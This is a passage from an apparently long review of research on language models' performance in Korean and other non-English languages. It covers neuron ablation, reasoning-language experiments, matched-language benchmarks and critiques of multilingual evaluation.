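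In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers found 300 to 500 neurons that were among the most important 1% for every Korean text they tried. They then switched off 100 of them at a time. The scores are percentages of correct final answers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English problems | 67.8 | 73.4 | 82.4 |
| Korean problems | 34.7 | 39.3 | 68.6 |
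| Korean, random neurons off | 34.6 | 39.0 | 74.0 |
| Korean, middle-layer Korean neurons off | 26.9 | 30.8 | 64.4 |
| Korean, early-layer Korean neurons off | 8.8 | 13.9 | 26.1 |

Switching off 100 early neurons did far more damage than switching off 100 random ones. Qwen 2.5 32B improved by five points when random neurons were switched off, so differences of that size may be noise, but switching off the early neurons had a much larger effect.

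Kim and colleagues interpret the early neurons as translating Korean into the model's internal English. The experiment shows only that the model needs these neurons to solve Korean problems. Turning off neurons that merely recognise Korean word endings could have the same effect. Some of the early neurons might also matter for English, and testing the model on English problems with them turned off would show whether they do. Kim and colleagues caution that they identified neurons important for handling Korean, not neurons that respond only to Korean.

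They also argue that internal translation works worse for mathematics than for general questions. Llama's average loss on correct answers to general exam questions was only 0.3 higher in Korean than in English, but its loss on solutions to arithmetic problems was 2.5 higher. The early Korean neurons were also less active on mathematics. Both findings have other possible explanations. The loss depends on both how well the model understands Korean questions and how well it writes Korean solutions, and mathematical text contains many digits and symbols that may not need Korean neurons.

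### Reinforcement learning in Korean

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. Kim and colleagues had the model write eight answers, each earning a reward of 2 if correct and −2 if wrong, plus a smaller reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format. They trained both unmodified models and models in which they had first adjusted 100 early Korean neurons. They made that adjustment using up to 1,000 worked solutions that started in English, moved to mixed English and Korean, and ended in Korean. GSM8K and MATH here are Korean versions of a school arithmetic test and a competition mathematics test, respectively.

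| Model and test | Gain from reinforcement learning alone | Gain after adjusting the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH | 3.4 | 8.7 |

Reinforcement learning alone helped little, except in Qwen3, which its developers had already trained to reason at length. After the adjustment, reinforcement learning helped more in every case. The models also corrected their own mistakes far more often. On MATH, Llama did so in 71% of cases, up from 6%.

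The adjustment helped more than the reinforcement learning. Llama's score on Korean MATH problems rose from 31.2% to 47.3%, almost equal to its 48.1% in English. A thousand solutions are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so Llama probably had the ability already and couldn't fully use it in Korean. Yoo and colleagues' results with sentences that mix Korean and English also suggested this. Self-correction improved less, from 34.7% to 43.2%, and stayed far below the 67.8% in English.

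It is less clear that better internal translation caused the gains. The solutions used for the adjustment began in English, so the models may have learned to work a problem out in written English before answering in Korean. Solutions in the opposite order helped less, which fits either explanation. The solutions also contained self-corrections, so it isn't surprising that models trained on them corrected themselves more often. Ordinary continued pretraining on the same solutions raised Llama's GSM8K score to 74.5%, compared with 74.9% from adjusting only the early neurons, although it helped less on MATH.

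### Why skills carry over and many facts don't

The three-stage account plausibly explains why training on English can raise scores in Korean. If the model uses the same middle layers to find opposites or solve equations in every language, then practice in English improves the steps that Korean questions also use. The model would still need Korean text to learn to interpret Korean input and produce Korean output.

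When a model is weak in a language, the failures do seem to occur in its first and last layers. When Harrasse and colleagues trained their models further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the last layers changed most. In Arabic, the tokenizer had cut many words into small fragments, and the first few layers mainly reassembled them. Failures in the last layers may also explain why, in Saito and colleagues' analysis, translation into Japanese depended so much more on Japanese text than translation from Japanese did.

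Benchmark results also fit this account. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) found that the better a model translated from English into a language, the better it did on most other tests in that language. For the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the typical correlation between test scores and the best measures of translation quality was about 0.9, but it was 0.62 for INCLUDE, a set of questions that depend on regional knowledge. The correlation doesn't prove that poor output causes poor scores, because models tend to do poorly at everything in languages with little training text.

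Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion from the shared features, that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. This seems right for skills, but less clearly so for facts. In experiments by Gaber and colleagues, small models that read an invented fact in Arabic could hardly use it in English.

Both can be true, because a model can share concepts across languages without being able to recall the same facts in each one. It can connect the word for "small" in every language to one representation and still have no link from the Korean spelling of an obscure name to what it learned under the English spelling, particularly when the two spellings have no tokens in common. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that supplying a name in its original spelling helped large models recall facts across scripts.

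Studies of how models store facts can't yet show whether a fact learned in one language transfers to others. Schut and colleagues found that Aya 23 stored the capitals of countries in about the same layers regardless of the question's language. But facts this well known appear in text in every major language, so the model could have learned them separately in each. A better test would trace an invented fact through a model that had read it in only one language.

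These studies also haven't measured how many of a model's answers on a Korean exam depend on the representations that languages share in its middle layers. A model might use those representations to answer an algebra question but answer a question on Korean housing law through connections it formed almost entirely from Korean text, and both answers would count the same in the score.

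## The same problems asked in two languages

Researchers can partly separate general capability from language proficiency by giving a model the same problems in English and Korean. The problems are equally hard in both languages, so the difference in scores, called the language gap, shows how much the model loses by working in Korean. If a model solves 90% of a set of math problems in English and 80% in Korean, the ten-point gap can't be due to weak mathematics.

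Most studies of this kind use arithmetic or logic puzzles because their answers are the same in every country, whereas the right answer to a medical question can vary by region. The puzzles need almost no local knowledge, so the gap between a model's scores in the two languages mainly reflects language proficiency and how well reasoning carries over.

### School arithmetic in 15 languages

The design goes back to 2022, when Shi and colleagues built MGSM by having 250 English problems translated by hand into ten languages, not including Korean. The problems have stayed the same since, so newer models may have seen some of the answers during training, perhaps more often in English.

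*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using templates that keep the story and leave gaps for names and numbers. A template might read "[Name] buys [a] boxes of [b] pencils and gives away [c]", and the number left is always a × b − c. The benchmark has 100 templates in each of 15 languages, with 20 versions of each, for a total of 30,000 problems. Korean is again missing. Japanese, which has similar grammar, is probably the best substitute.

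The team tested open models of many sizes and fitted a formula for the chance p that a model solves a given problem. The formula predicts the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), as a sum of effects from the model and the language. It also adjusts separately for each model, model family, language and template, so that one very hard template or unusually good family doesn't distort the result. Each effect below is for an increase of one standard deviation.

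| Feature | Change in log-odds | A model at 50% would move to |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | +1.77 | 85% |
| Amount of web text in the language | +0.77 | 68% |
| Reasoning at length before answering | +0.67 | 66% |
| Grammatical distance from English | −0.25 | 44% |

The paper's detailed results give 1.88 for model size instead of 1.77, but the order is the same. By this formula, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

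Larger models and longer reasoning both narrowed the gap for languages with little web text, but neither did much for languages whose grammar is far from English. Korean has plenty of web text and very different grammar, so they may do little to reduce its disadvantage. The gap in percentage points could still shrink as models improve. If asking in Korean lowers a model's log-odds of answering correctly by 0.5, a model that scores 50% in English scores 38% in Korean, but a model that scores 95% in English scores 92% in Korean.

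The formula explains 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models do in particular languages. When the team left out one language and predicted its scores from the others, the error was 3.2 points for the language's average score and 6.0 points for a single model's score in that language. A developer's choice of training text may account for some of what the formula misses. The OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models, whose pretraining text was about 90% English, scored 42 and 25 points higher in English than in the other languages. The difference was 7 points for EuroLLM, whose pretraining text was about half English. These families differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

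Memorised answers don't seem to have inflated scores in English more than in other languages. Models scored 3.1 points lower on the new versions than on the original problems, and the drop was smallest in English (1.7 points) and largest in Russian (5.5). If models had memorised the English originals, the drop should have been largest in English, though the uncertainty for individual languages is large.

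### English and Korean puzzles

*NOLLI*, a benchmark by Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), has eight puzzle types that exist in both English and Korean, including sudoku, minesweeper and truth-and-lies problems. The same program generates both versions, and the researchers wrote the wording in each language themselves, without machine translation.

They set the difficulty by trial. They adjusted the English puzzles until Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75% of the easy ones, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, and then used the same settings in Korean. Averaged over the eight types, its scores were:

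| Difficulty | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Medium | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| Hard | 26.1 | 26.8 |

Harder puzzles did not produce a gap between the two languages. The team also tested 15 other models, 12 of which scored above 3% overall. The table shows seven of those 12, with scores averaged over the three difficulty levels. The last two columns are for a separate task, deciphering a coded message.

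| Model | Puzzles, English | Puzzles, Korean | Cipher, English | Cipher, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 95.3 | 93.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 93.0 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.8 | 73.7 | 84.7 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.3 | 69.5 | 65.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.5 | 44.5 | 74.3 | 5.7 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (South Korea) | 30.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| Solar Open 100B (South Korea) | 14.7 | 17.4 | 21.3 | 0.0 |

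On the eight shared puzzle types, the gap for the 12 models ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English. All of these fall within the 10-point margin that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. That margin is generous, but most of the gaps were only a point or two. The Korean in these puzzles is short and repetitive, and a sudoku is mostly digits. The result is therefore good evidence that recent models can reason as well about a problem posed in simple Korean as in English, but it doesn't show that they read difficult Korean as well as difficult English.

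The cipher task is different because the Korean version uses Korean letters. Hangul groups its letters into syllable blocks, so 나 (*na*) consists of ㄴ and ㅏ, and moving the consonant one place along the alphabet gives 다 (*da*). In a follow-up test, models moved letters correctly 97.9% of the time when the blocks were already taken apart. Accuracy was 26.7% when they had to take the blocks apart first, and 28.2% when they had to put the letters back together afterwards. This may be because tokenizers usually hide the letters inside a block, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The models from both Korean developers in the table scored zero on the Korean cipher, so extra Korean text doesn't seem to teach the skill by itself.

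One Korean-only task requires the model to work out how two people are related and choose the right kinship term. Korean has separate words for a father's elder and younger brothers, for instance, and the puzzle doesn't define them. All 12 models did worse on this task than on the ordinary Korean puzzles. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, fell from 82.3% to 45.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.7% to 69.0%. Better reasoning evidently doesn't supply the vocabulary, although the kinship puzzles also differ in length and format.

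### Misreading the question or reasoning badly

A model can lose points in Korean by misunderstanding the question, reasoning worse, or writing the answer badly. Ko, Son and Choi (2025), in *Understand, Solve and Translate*, tried to separate the first two causes using HRM8K, a set of 8,011 math problems in both Korean and English. About 1,400 come from Korean olympiads, university entrance exams and teachers' exams, and the rest from English benchmarks. The researchers varied the language of the question and the language of the written reasoning separately. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

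| Model | Korean question, Korean reasoning | Korean question, English reasoning | English question, English reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 41 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58 | 60 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 26 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 55 |

Letting a model reason in English about a Korean question raised its score by one point on average. Asking the question in English as well added another 11 points. Ko, Son and Choi concluded that models mainly have trouble understanding Korean questions.

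They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 130,000 examples that restate a Korean question in English, solve it in English and translate the solution into Korean. Its score on the Korean questions rose from 39.5% to 50.4%, just below the original model's 51.1% in English. This doesn't show that the gap closed, because the examples also gave the model practice in mathematics and could have raised its English score too.

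The experiment lacks a fourth condition, an English question with Korean reasoning, because models given an English question tended to slip out of Korean. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) covers all four conditions for other languages. It tested s1, a family of Qwen2.5 models that had further training on 1,000 English examples of long reasoning, and forced the 14-billion-parameter version to reason in a chosen language. On MGSM, the scores were:

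| Condition | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reasoning in English | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Question in English, reasoning in this language | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Question in this language, reasoning in English | 83.6 | 59.6 |
| Question and reasoning in this language | 82.0 | 44.4 |

Reasoning in Japanese lowered the model's score by almost nothing, while asking the question in Japanese lowered it by about 11 points. In Swahili, in which Qwen is much less proficient, both changes lowered the score, and the language of the question still had the larger effect. If Korean resembles Japanese here, the two studies' results agree.

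Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, also tested how well models wrote their answers. They used models that reason at length in English before replying, and ten languages, including Korean. To remove misunderstandings, they inserted the English version of the question at the start of the model's reasoning. To remove mistakes in the reply, they took the answer directly from the reasoning. The part of the gap due to understanding is then

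½ × [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)],

where S₀ is the ordinary score, S_U the score with the English question inserted, S_T the score with the answer taken from the reasoning, and S_UT the score with both changes. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 90.7% in Korean. The three altered Korean scores were 93.1%, 89.6% and 92.8%, so understanding accounts for ½ × (2.4 + 3.2) = 2.8 of the 5.8 points. Writing the reply accounts for none. Kang and colleagues assign whatever is left to reasoning, here three points.

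Their conclusion that failure to understand the question causes most of the gap is based largely on languages with little training text. In Swahili, inserting the English question raised the score from 29.3% to 88.0%. The Korean gap was much smaller, and on the hardest problems it was only about one point. Each set had 125 problems, so a Korean gap of 5.8 points is about seven problems, too few to divide precisely between causes.

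Enevoldsen and colleagues disagree that the difficulty is mainly in reading, and conclude that models lose accuracy at every stage. They checked whether a solution contained the right numbers from the question, the right intermediate results and the right final answer. The effect of a language's web text, in log-odds, was 0.32 for the numbers, 0.45 for the intermediate results and 0.77 for the final answer.

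The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because checking for copied numbers misses some misunderstandings. A model that misreads "half as many" as "half more" will still copy the right numbers, and its mistake will first show up in an intermediate result. But part of the loss probably does occur in the later steps. Only 77.1% of the Marathi answers followed the instruction to put the final number in a box, compared with 94.5% of the German ones, and answers that couldn't be extracted were scored as wrong.

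### Longer reasoning and reasoning in Korean

Models trained to reason at length mostly do so in English, but long reasoning helps in other languages too. When the s1 researchers raised the limit on reasoning from 500 to 8,000 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter model's average score in languages other than English rose by 9.4 points, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rose by only 1.8. The larger s1 model scored 92.8% in English and 83.6% in Japanese, up from 82.0% and 70.4% for the Qwen model it was built from. Its extra training contained no Japanese, so the gain in Japanese is a clear case of cross-lingual transfer in reasoning. The gap between the two languages narrowed only slightly, from 11.6 points to 9.2.

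Part of this transfer depends on the language skill the model already had. In its English reasoning, s1 often quoted a phrase from a Japanese question and worked out what it meant before calculating. The benefit was mostly limited to science and mathematics. More reasoning did not improve scores on Indonesian cultural questions and lowered them on a test of food customs around the world.

Korean users may want to read a model's reasoning in Korean, to check it or learn from it. Forcing the 32-billion-parameter s1 model to reason in the language of the question lowered its score by less than a point in well-resourced languages and by about seven points in the others. Training models to reason in Korean is a stronger test, because a model may do worse when forced to reason in a language it hasn't practised reasoning in.

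In *Isolating the Language Shell*, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of each model on about 7,200 school problems with questions in Korean. One copy learned from worked solutions in English, another from Korean translations of the same solutions, and the third from English solutions with key terms in Korean. The table shows the scores of two 4-billion-parameter models on Korean questions from a different test.

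| Worked solutions | Qwen3, easy | Qwen3, medium | Gemma 3, easy | Gemma 3, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.8 | 19.2 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| English | 88.8 | 35.2 | 59.2 | 11.2 |
| Korean | 82.8 | 25.6 | 57.6 | 14.0 |
| English with Korean terms | 85.2 | 40.8 | 62.4 | 11.2 |

Qwen did 6 points worse on easy problems and nearly 10 points worse on medium ones after training on Korean solutions instead of English ones. These differences are probably not due to chance, though each set has only 125 problems. Gemma showed no clear difference. Models trained on mixed solutions did at least as well as those trained on English ones in most cases, but they wrote their reasoning on the medium problems almost entirely in English.

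With much more training, the gap between reasoning in English and reasoning in another language becomes small. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10 billion tokens of worked problems in each of several languages. For each language, they compared a version that reasoned in that language with one that reasoned in English about the same questions. The version reasoning in English scored 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average across tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. Earlier work with far less training data had found gaps averaging about 19 points on competition mathematics, and a similar gap in Korean.

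The new gap on competition mathematics was still 5 to 7 points in French, German, Spanish and Chinese, and 12 in Swahili. Korean was not included, but Chinese, which also has its own script, had an average gap of 3.1 points.

Lasbordes and colleagues then replaced the middle layers of each version that reasoned in its own language with those of a model trained on English reasoning. The altered models still reasoned in their own languages, and the replacement closed over 80% of the gap in French and German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. This fits the idea that middle layers function similarly across languages, but the Chinese result suggests these layers aren't fully interchangeable.

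Improving a model's reasoning doesn't always make it reason more in English. In the moral-reasoning experiments of *MET*, which included Korean, training a small Qwen model on its own correct answers made it reason in the user's language far more often and also improved its judgements. Both experiments with worked problems used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so reasoning in Korean could hurt performance even less in the strongest models of 2026.

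### Translation errors, odd wording and longer text

A matched comparison is fair only if translation doesn't change the problem. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes cases where it did. In a French medical question, a 14-year-old boy with breast growth becomes a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. A Danish law question turns 200 acres into 200 hectares, about two and a half times as much land. In a Slovenian question, two answer options become the same phrase, so a model can't reliably choose the right one.

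Such errors usually harm the translated version, so they make models look worse in the target language than they are. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that correcting MGSM's data and standardising how answers are scored made the gap much smaller, and that it disappeared for some languages, especially in large models. Errors in the Japanese text could therefore explain some of the 11 points that s1 lost on Japanese questions.

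The newer benchmarks are checked more carefully. In Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, native speakers revised every template, and the team reviewed each template that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong to check whether the problem itself was flawed. One problem had asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, which could mean a difference in percentage points or a ratio.

Korean examiners wrote some of HRM8K's problems in Korean, and these were then translated into English, so any translation errors should lower the English score. Qwen2.5 7B still scored higher in English, at 21.1% compared with 11.8% on the Korean originals. Neither faulty translation nor unnatural Korean can easily explain that gap.

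Unnatural wording can also make a gap look too small. A Korean problem that keeps dollars, miles and English sentence patterns may be easier for a model trained mostly on English than one written by a Korean teacher. Enevoldsen and colleagues cite evidence that leaving English units in translated problems inflates scores, so they replaced units, currencies and cultural references with local ones.

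The remaining objection is that Korean's extra tokens could make a model lose track of a long solution or run out of room. Kwon and colleagues found that Korean solutions were 31% longer than English ones with Qwen's tokenizer and 15% longer with Gemma's. But German solutions were also much longer and showed no clear drop in performance, while Chinese solutions showed a drop even though they were only 6% longer for Qwen. When the researchers counted only the medium problems that both Qwen versions finished within the length limit, English's advantage over Korean grew from 9.6 to 13.3 points, so the gap isn't explained by Korean solutions being cut off early.

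In the s1 experiments, models were less accurate when they reasoned in languages that needed more tokens (r = −0.81). Those were mostly languages the models knew poorly, such as Swahili and Telugu, so the extra tokens may not be the cause. In Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, models were not detectably worse in a language when their tokenizers split it into more pieces than other models' tokenizers did. Tokenization could still contribute to the lower accuracy in languages whose grammar is far from English, because those languages also need the most tokens and the study can't separate the two effects. The Korean cipher is the clearest case where tokenization may matter a great deal, but it requires a model to take syllables apart, which arithmetic problems never do.

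## What multilingual benchmark scores measure

Measuring a language gap takes two scores, one in English and one in the target language. Developers of large models usually publish an average over many languages on a standard test instead, and treat a rise in it as multilingual progress. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that the most popular of these tests measure mathematics (e.g. MT-AIME24 and PolyMath) or factual recall (e.g. Global-MMLU and INCLUDE), not skill in the languages. If they are right, a higher average is weak evidence that a model's Korean, for example, has improved.

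### Mathematics in many languages

MT-AIME24 is a machine translation of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for American school students. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has better translations and covers 500 problems in 18 languages, including Korean. Its problems span four levels, from school arithmetic to olympiads and research mathematics. GPT-4o drafted most of the translations, mathematicians listed the terms that had to be right, and language experts corrected the drafts. In the Korean drafts, the experts found mistakes that changed the content of 4% of the problems at the two middle levels and 7% at the top level. The figures were 13% to 15% in Japanese and 15% to 20% in Swahili. MT-AIME24 probably contains some similar mistakes.

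Neither test requires much reading. Above PolyMath's easiest level, formulas make up about half the text, and they look the same in every language. The overall PolyMath score also gives more weight to harder problems, where a language gap is hard to see. Kang and colleagues, who used PolyMath to compare languages, left out the top level because their models did uniformly badly on it. Wang and colleagues still found differences of up to 10 points between languages. They also found that models generally did better when told to think in English than in the language of the question, as in the s1 experiments.

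### American knowledge in translation

Global-MMLU is a version of the MMLU exams in 42 languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. At least three reviewers marked whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers agreed that it required one of these.

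By this rule, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of the questions tagged with a region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. All the questions in the Moral Scenarios subject counted as culturally sensitive because the instructions ask about moral standards in the US. When a model answers such questions in Korean, it uses knowledge of the United States, which it can learn from English text. A higher score on translated MMLU therefore doesn't show that a model knows more about Korea.

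Models did better on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others:

| Models | Culturally sensitive questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Mid-sized | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Large | 66.8% | 61.6% |

Singh and colleagues attribute models' higher scores on culturally sensitive questions to the subjects those questions cover. About 82% of them come from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well, while 45% of the other questions come from science, technology and mathematics. On a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language, models did worse on the culturally sensitive ones. Having equal numbers of each kind wouldn't reverse the result by itself, so the mix of subjects probably changed too. The raw gap is a poor measure of how much cultural knowledge matters.

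Singh and colleagues also compared the ranking of the 14 models on each type of question with their ranking on the full sample. On average, 5.7 models per language changed places on the culturally sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the other questions. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the other questions make up 72% of the full sample.

The Korean results show some effect of language proficiency. Two models with strong support for Korean, Aya Expanse 32B and Command R+, scored higher on culturally sensitive questions when people translated them than when machines did. The difference was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 32B.

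### Exams that people sit

Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) avoided translation in *INCLUDE* by collecting 197,243 questions in 44 languages from exams in 52 countries. The exams include those for school, university, professional certificates and licences such as driving licences. Native speakers checked about 60% of the questions against the original documents, and the rest came from existing datasets.

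Labelling every question would have cost too much, so the team labelled whole exams. Mathematics exams are labelled independent of region, exams on local law explicitly regional, and exams on a country's history cultural. A fourth label, implicitly regional, covers subjects such as business, where local practice might matter. An exam's label can be wrong for many of its questions. For example, most KMMLU questions come from Korean exams but need no facts about Korea.

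GPT-4o answered about 77% of a sample of INCLUDE correctly. Of the three types of regional question, it did worst on cultural ones, but it also did poorly in mathematics and chemistry, which don't depend on region. Comparing general with regional history is fairer because the subject stays the same. GPT-4o did better on general history in every language that had both kinds of exam except Telugu.

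Other results suggest that the model lacked particular knowledge. In Persian it scored 43.2% on professional certificates but over 66% in geography and sociology, which a model that could barely read Persian would not have achieved. In Greek it averaged 71.3% but scored 54.1% on medical licence questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that low scores reflect gaps in regional knowledge more than a general failure to understand the language.

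The format of the answer can lower a score. Letting GPT-4o write up to 512 tokens instead of 50 raised its average score by 3.1 points. Its scores rose by 17.2 points in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian, where it often explained the context before choosing an option. A developer who limited answers to 50 tokens to save money would have underestimated the model in those languages.

INCLUDE detects large differences in language proficiency. Aya Expanse 32B scored 44.1% in languages that its developers had not deliberately included in its training text but whose script appeared in that text. When the script was also new, models often scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

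### Six models and their users

Skorobogat and colleagues compared benchmark scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people enter any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They tested Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, and a version that doesn't. They chose models of similar strength because, in a mix of small and large models, the large ones would lead on everything and any two tests would seem to agree.

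| Test | Correlation with an English test of the same skill | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | 0.94 (AIME25) | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE | 0.83 (MMLU-Pro) | −0.26 |

The thinking versions of the models scored over 20 points higher than the non-thinking versions on MT-AIME24, a translated version of the 2024 AIME math competition, but users rated them about the same or lower. Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that better reasoning and recall can raise multilingual scores without making a model more useful to people who speak languages other than English.

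These correlations compare the order of the models, using Spearman's formula

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. With six models this becomes 1 − Σd²/35. A correlation of 0.94 means that two neighbouring models swapped places and the other four kept theirs.

The correlations with user ratings are very imprecise. By a standard approximation, a measured value of −0.09 from six models could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and say they use the figures to show a contrast in direction.

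The six models are also thinking and non-thinking versions of just three models, so a high correlation between two mathematics tests is easy to get. Suppose the three thinking versions take the top three places on both tests, which is likely given their large lead. Even if the order within each half were random, Σd² would average 8, giving an average correlation of 1 − 8/35 = 0.77. So the 0.94 mostly reflects thinking models being better at competition mathematics in any language. This fits the s1 experiments, where training on English reasoning raised scores in Japanese. But a correlation between rankings doesn't measure the language gap, because the order would stay the same if all six models lost ten points by working in Korean.

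User ratings are also an imperfect standard. People vote partly on length, layout and tone, and they may not notice a wrong date in a fluent answer. Few of their prompts are likely to resemble competition mathematics problems. A test can therefore disagree with user ratings and still be a good test of what it covers. Skorobogat and colleagues make a similar point about English, where nobody would use an AIME score to judge how well a model reads. They object mainly to labeling a mathematics score "multilingual", and they are right about that.

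### Logical, factual and linguistic errors

Skorobogat and colleagues also classified by hand every error that the thinking version of Qwen3-235B made in 11 languages. On MT-AIME24, most were mistakes in logic or arithmetic. In French, Russian and Thai all of them were, though with only 30 problems in each language, that may be just a few errors. On INCLUDE, most were factual errors, including over 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese. In four other models, misunderstandings of the question rarely made up more than 25% of the errors in a language on MT-AIME24, or more than 10% on INCLUDE.

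This finding can be true even if, as Ko, Son and Choi found, models lose points in Korean mainly because they misunderstand the question. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems in English and 75% in Korean. Of its 25 errors per hundred Korean problems, it would make about 20 in English too. If misunderstood Korean caused the other five, misunderstanding would account for a fifth of its Korean errors but for the whole gap between its English and Korean scores.

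The label "factual" is harder to interpret. When a model gets a Greek medical rule wrong, it probably hasn't read enough Greek text about medical rules. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that such gaps aren't multilingual failures because they persist when the model works in English. But a fact recorded mainly in Greek would be missing in English too, and training on more Greek text might fill the gap. They label gaps in regional knowledge separately, and that label covers 6% to 14% of errors in some cases, but regional facts are hard to separate from other facts in a test made from local exams. Their analysis supports the claim that INCLUDE errors are rarely misreadings, but not the claim that INCLUDE scores depend on general capability, because local knowledge is neither reading skill nor a general ability.

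Skorobogat and colleagues also checked which language the models reasoned in. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, reasoned in English 93% to 100% of the time for most languages on MT-AIME24, and GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open models, did so 91% to 99% of the time on INCLUDE. Skorobogat and colleagues infer that the errors happen in English and so can't be failures in the target language. However, MiMo-V2-Flash often reasoned in the language of the question, though this did not improve its scores. Qwen3-235B always reasoned in the language of the question on INCLUDE, and the main analysis uses its INCLUDE errors.

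An error a model makes while reasoning in English can still come from poor transfer between languages. The model may have seen a fact only in Bengali during training and be unable to recall it after restating the question in English. Gaber and colleagues' experiments with invented facts suggest that this could happen often, at least in smaller models.

### Translating a passage out and back

Skorobogat and colleagues propose testing models with round-trip translation. A model translates an English passage into another language and then translates its own version back into English. A second model compares the result with the original and deducts points for lost meaning: 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement. The pass mark is 80 out of 100, so a single critical error is enough to fail. The method requires no reference translation, and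 the judge needs to read only English.

Pass rates correlated at 0.94 with user ratings for the same six models. This figure is based on one run in each of Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. The small sample is less of a problem here because the true correlation is probably still above 0.5. However, the six models are only three pairs, and the ratings partly reflect style.

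Their full benchmark, Lost in Translation, is harder. It sends 200 passages through each of eight chains of four languages before returning to English. The passages include research abstracts, slang and text with implied meanings. The percentages of passes for a few models show where language proficiency still limits them:

| Model | Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | Average of two chains with low-resource languages | Average of all eight chains |
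|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0 | 59.2 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.5 | 32.0 | 71.9 |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 84.0 | 2.8 | 56.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.5 | 0.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 82.5 | 1.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.0 | 0.2 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 84.5 | 7.2 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 87.5 | 1.0 | 52.4 |

The best models preserve most of the meaning through a chain that includes Korean, so basic proficiency in Korean probably isn't what limits them. Chains with low-resource languages such as Amharic and Quechua are far harder. The thinking versions of Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B beat their non-thinking counterparts by 10 to 12 points over all eight chains. This complicates the argument against the older benchmarks, because a gain from thinking doesn't by itself show that a test is unrelated to language.

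In round-trip translation, a good final English version doesn't guarantee a good translation in between. For example, a Korean speaker asking a grandmother whether she has eaten should use an honorific form like *jinji deusyeosseoyo*, but a model might choose *bap meogeosseo*, which suits a close friend. Both translate back to "Have you eaten?", so the English doesn't show the mistake. All the passages also start in English, so the model only has to understand its own Korean, never a text by a Korean writer.

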